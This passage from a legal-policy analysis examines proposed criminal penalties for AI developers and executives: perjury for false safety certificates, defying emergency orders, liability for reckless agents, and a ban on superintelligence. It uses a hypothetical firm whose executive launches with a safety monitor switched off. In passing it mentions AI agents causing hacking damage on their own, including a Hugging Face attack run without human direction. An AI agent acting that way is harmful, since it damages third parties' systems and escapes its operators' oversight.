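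| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Running an agent that causes hacking damage | Knowing about the agent, reckless about the damage | Not reported |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Failing to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew or had reason to know what the agent could do | Not reported |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Breaking a ban or pause on advanced AI development | Not reported | 20 years |

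#### False safety certificates

An early version of SB 1047 would have made some developers certify a model's safety before training it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that April, would have required the developer to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as enabling $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude this possibility would have had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury.

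A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that the conclusion was a lie, because it was a prediction about a model that didn't exist yet, and honest experts could disagree about it. The reasons given for it would have been easier to check. If Moss had written that the model would perform worse than an older, safe one while he had a forecast showing the opposite, a jury could find that he lied.

The bill excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other safety requirements. But California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement by someone who doesn't know whether it is true as equivalent to a knowing lie, although a person who honestly believes the statement isn't guilty. An executive who signed without reading the evidence could therefore have been at greater risk of a perjury conviction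 than one who read it and misjudged it. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, the month before the governor vetoed the bill.

#### Defying an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to willfully violate an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model, or to willfully direct or induce someone else to violate it. According to the bill's text, posted by Rep. Trahan's office, the penalty would be a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The civil penalty for violating the same order requires no particular state of mind.

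Willfulness is usually the hardest mental state to prove, but it is much easier to prove when there is an order. The order would have to name the developer and the model, describe the restriction, and give a timeline for compliance. If Moss received the order on 5 March and kept the model running on 6 March, he couldn't plausibly claim he didn't know the rule.

The order would also cover modified copies of the model and, unless the order said otherwise, new models trained largely on the model's outputs. An engineer who fine-tuned a copy for a customer could therefore violate the order. She would be guilty only if she acted willfully, which would depend heavily on what her managers had told her about the order.

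The company's criminal fine could be much smaller than its civil penalty, so criminal liability mainly adds the threat of prison. Larkfield's 26 days of defiance could cost up to $260 million in civil penalties, because each day counts separately. That daily rule doesn't apply to the criminal fine, which might be only $1 million if a court treated the 26 days as one violation. Prosecutors could instead ask for twice the company's gain, but if Larkfield gained $1 million a day, that would be only $52 million.

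The bill also limits what a defendant could argue. A court enforcing a final order may not reexamine whether the order was valid, and this limit seems to cover prosecutions too, since the criminal penalty is in the same subsection. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so Moss could face charges for ignoring an order that no judge had reviewed. The sponsors reasonably want to stop a developer from running a dangerous model while it disputes an emergency order. But a defendant facing prison would have a serious constitutional objection if he had never had a fair chance to challenge the order.

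#### Reckless agents and missing safeguards

The AI Agent Accountability Act, the hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, is meant to fill the gap in the CFAA. According to MeriTalk, it would cover operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Read literally, that wording would require a court to decide whether software had consciously disregarded a risk. The sensible reading is that the operator must be reckless, and the sponsors could make this clear with a small change.

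The standard for developers is lower because constructive knowledge is enough. Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Congress can make carelessness a crime if it says so clearly. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a railroad supervisor in Alaska under the Clean Water Act, which punishes negligent spills. A backhoe operator on his project had broken an oil pipeline, and the supervisor got six months in prison. Long sentences for ordinary negligence are much rarer.

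Larkfield would face a serious risk of liability under this bill. It rated its own model high-risk in cybersecurity, so it could hardly deny knowing that the model could hack. A monitor that stayed off for 30 days also looks like a missing safeguard. A competitor that never tested its model could more plausibly claim ignorance, but "reason to know" limits that advantage, because a jury could find that any competent developer would have tested.

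The bill's opponents object to blaming the maker at all. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, compares it to making car manufacturers pay for a robbery because one of their cars was used in the getaway. The comparison fits a case in which a customer directs a model to attack a bank, but not the Hugging Face attack, in which the developer itself was running the agents and no one was directing them. The article also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. Several Republican senators made the same argument at the September hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

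#### Building a forbidden model

The heaviest proposed sentence is in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, about the same penalty as for illegally designing a nuclear weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.

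The missing detail is what a violator would have to know. A company can't be sure before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so a ban that required such knowledge would be almost impossible to enforce in time. A pause defined by computing power would be much simpler, because a developer knows how many operations it plans to use.

The bill faces strong opposition, but lawmakers do support some criminal penalties for AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act in April, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Nobody defends that conduct, and it is easier to describe than a failure to install reasonable safeguards.

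### Whether prison would deter what penalties don't

Suppose Moss gets a $2 million bonus for launching on time. If California later collects $2 million from Larkfield, the shareholders pay and Moss keeps his bonus. Developers can also shift civil liability to their customers by contract, as Dickinson Wright reports one large provider has done. But no insurer, employer or customer can serve a prison sentence for Moss.

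The threat of prison can also influence executives whose company couldn't pay for the harm. Larkfield has $5 billion and could cause a $100 billion disaster, so a larger penalty wouldn't change its incentives much, but its executives would still care about ten years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicted at the hearing that companies would focus more on how they train their agents if they were liable for what those agents did. That is plausible, although nobody has tested it on AI developers.

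The threat is only as good as the chance of carrying it out. If the government has a 1 in 4 chance of discovering the missing monitor, a 1 in 5 chance of then convicting Moss, and a judge would sentence him to two years, his average punishment is:

1/4 × 1/5 × 730 days ≈ 37 days

He might think a $2 million bonus was worth the risk of prison, or he might be terrified of any chance of it. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. More inspectors might therefore deter more violations than longer sentences would, and they would also make civil penalties more effective.

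Proof is a related problem, because prosecutors need evidence of one person's state of mind and large companies divide work among many people. Prosecutors can partly address this by offering leniency to junior employees who testify, though the HealthSouth trial shows that this doesn't always work. Ohm, who thinks criminal law has some role, told senators that the need to prove intent could limit it. He also proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Injured people could then collect damages without proving what Moss was thinking.

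The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids, and courts resolve real doubts in the defendant's favor. A bill that requires "reasonable safeguards" is open to a vagueness objection because an engineer can't be sure what the phrase demands, especially when experts disagree about which safeguards work. A bill that punishes defying a written order or signing a false certificate avoids nearly all of that problem. Legislators could reserve criminal penalties for those clear acts and leave disputes about reasonable care to civil courts.

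Critics also worry that engineers would stop putting safety problems in writing. If an email about a missing monitor might send a colleague to prison, a cautious lawyer will tell everyone to call instead. Investigators and people trying to prevent the next accident would then learn less. Aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them unless they involve accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly protect prompt, honest incident reports while still punishing people who hide incidents.

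The same fear could drive careful people out of the jobs where they are most needed. The head of safety at a frontier developer knows the most about its dangers, so she would be the easiest person to convict of a crime that requires knowledge. She might resign, and the company might replace her with someone who worries less and asks fewer questions. A law could reduce that risk by putting the duty on whoever has the power to stop a launch. If the head of safety warned Moss in writing that the monitor was off and he launched anyway, her email should protect her and be used to convict him, since it shows that he knew.
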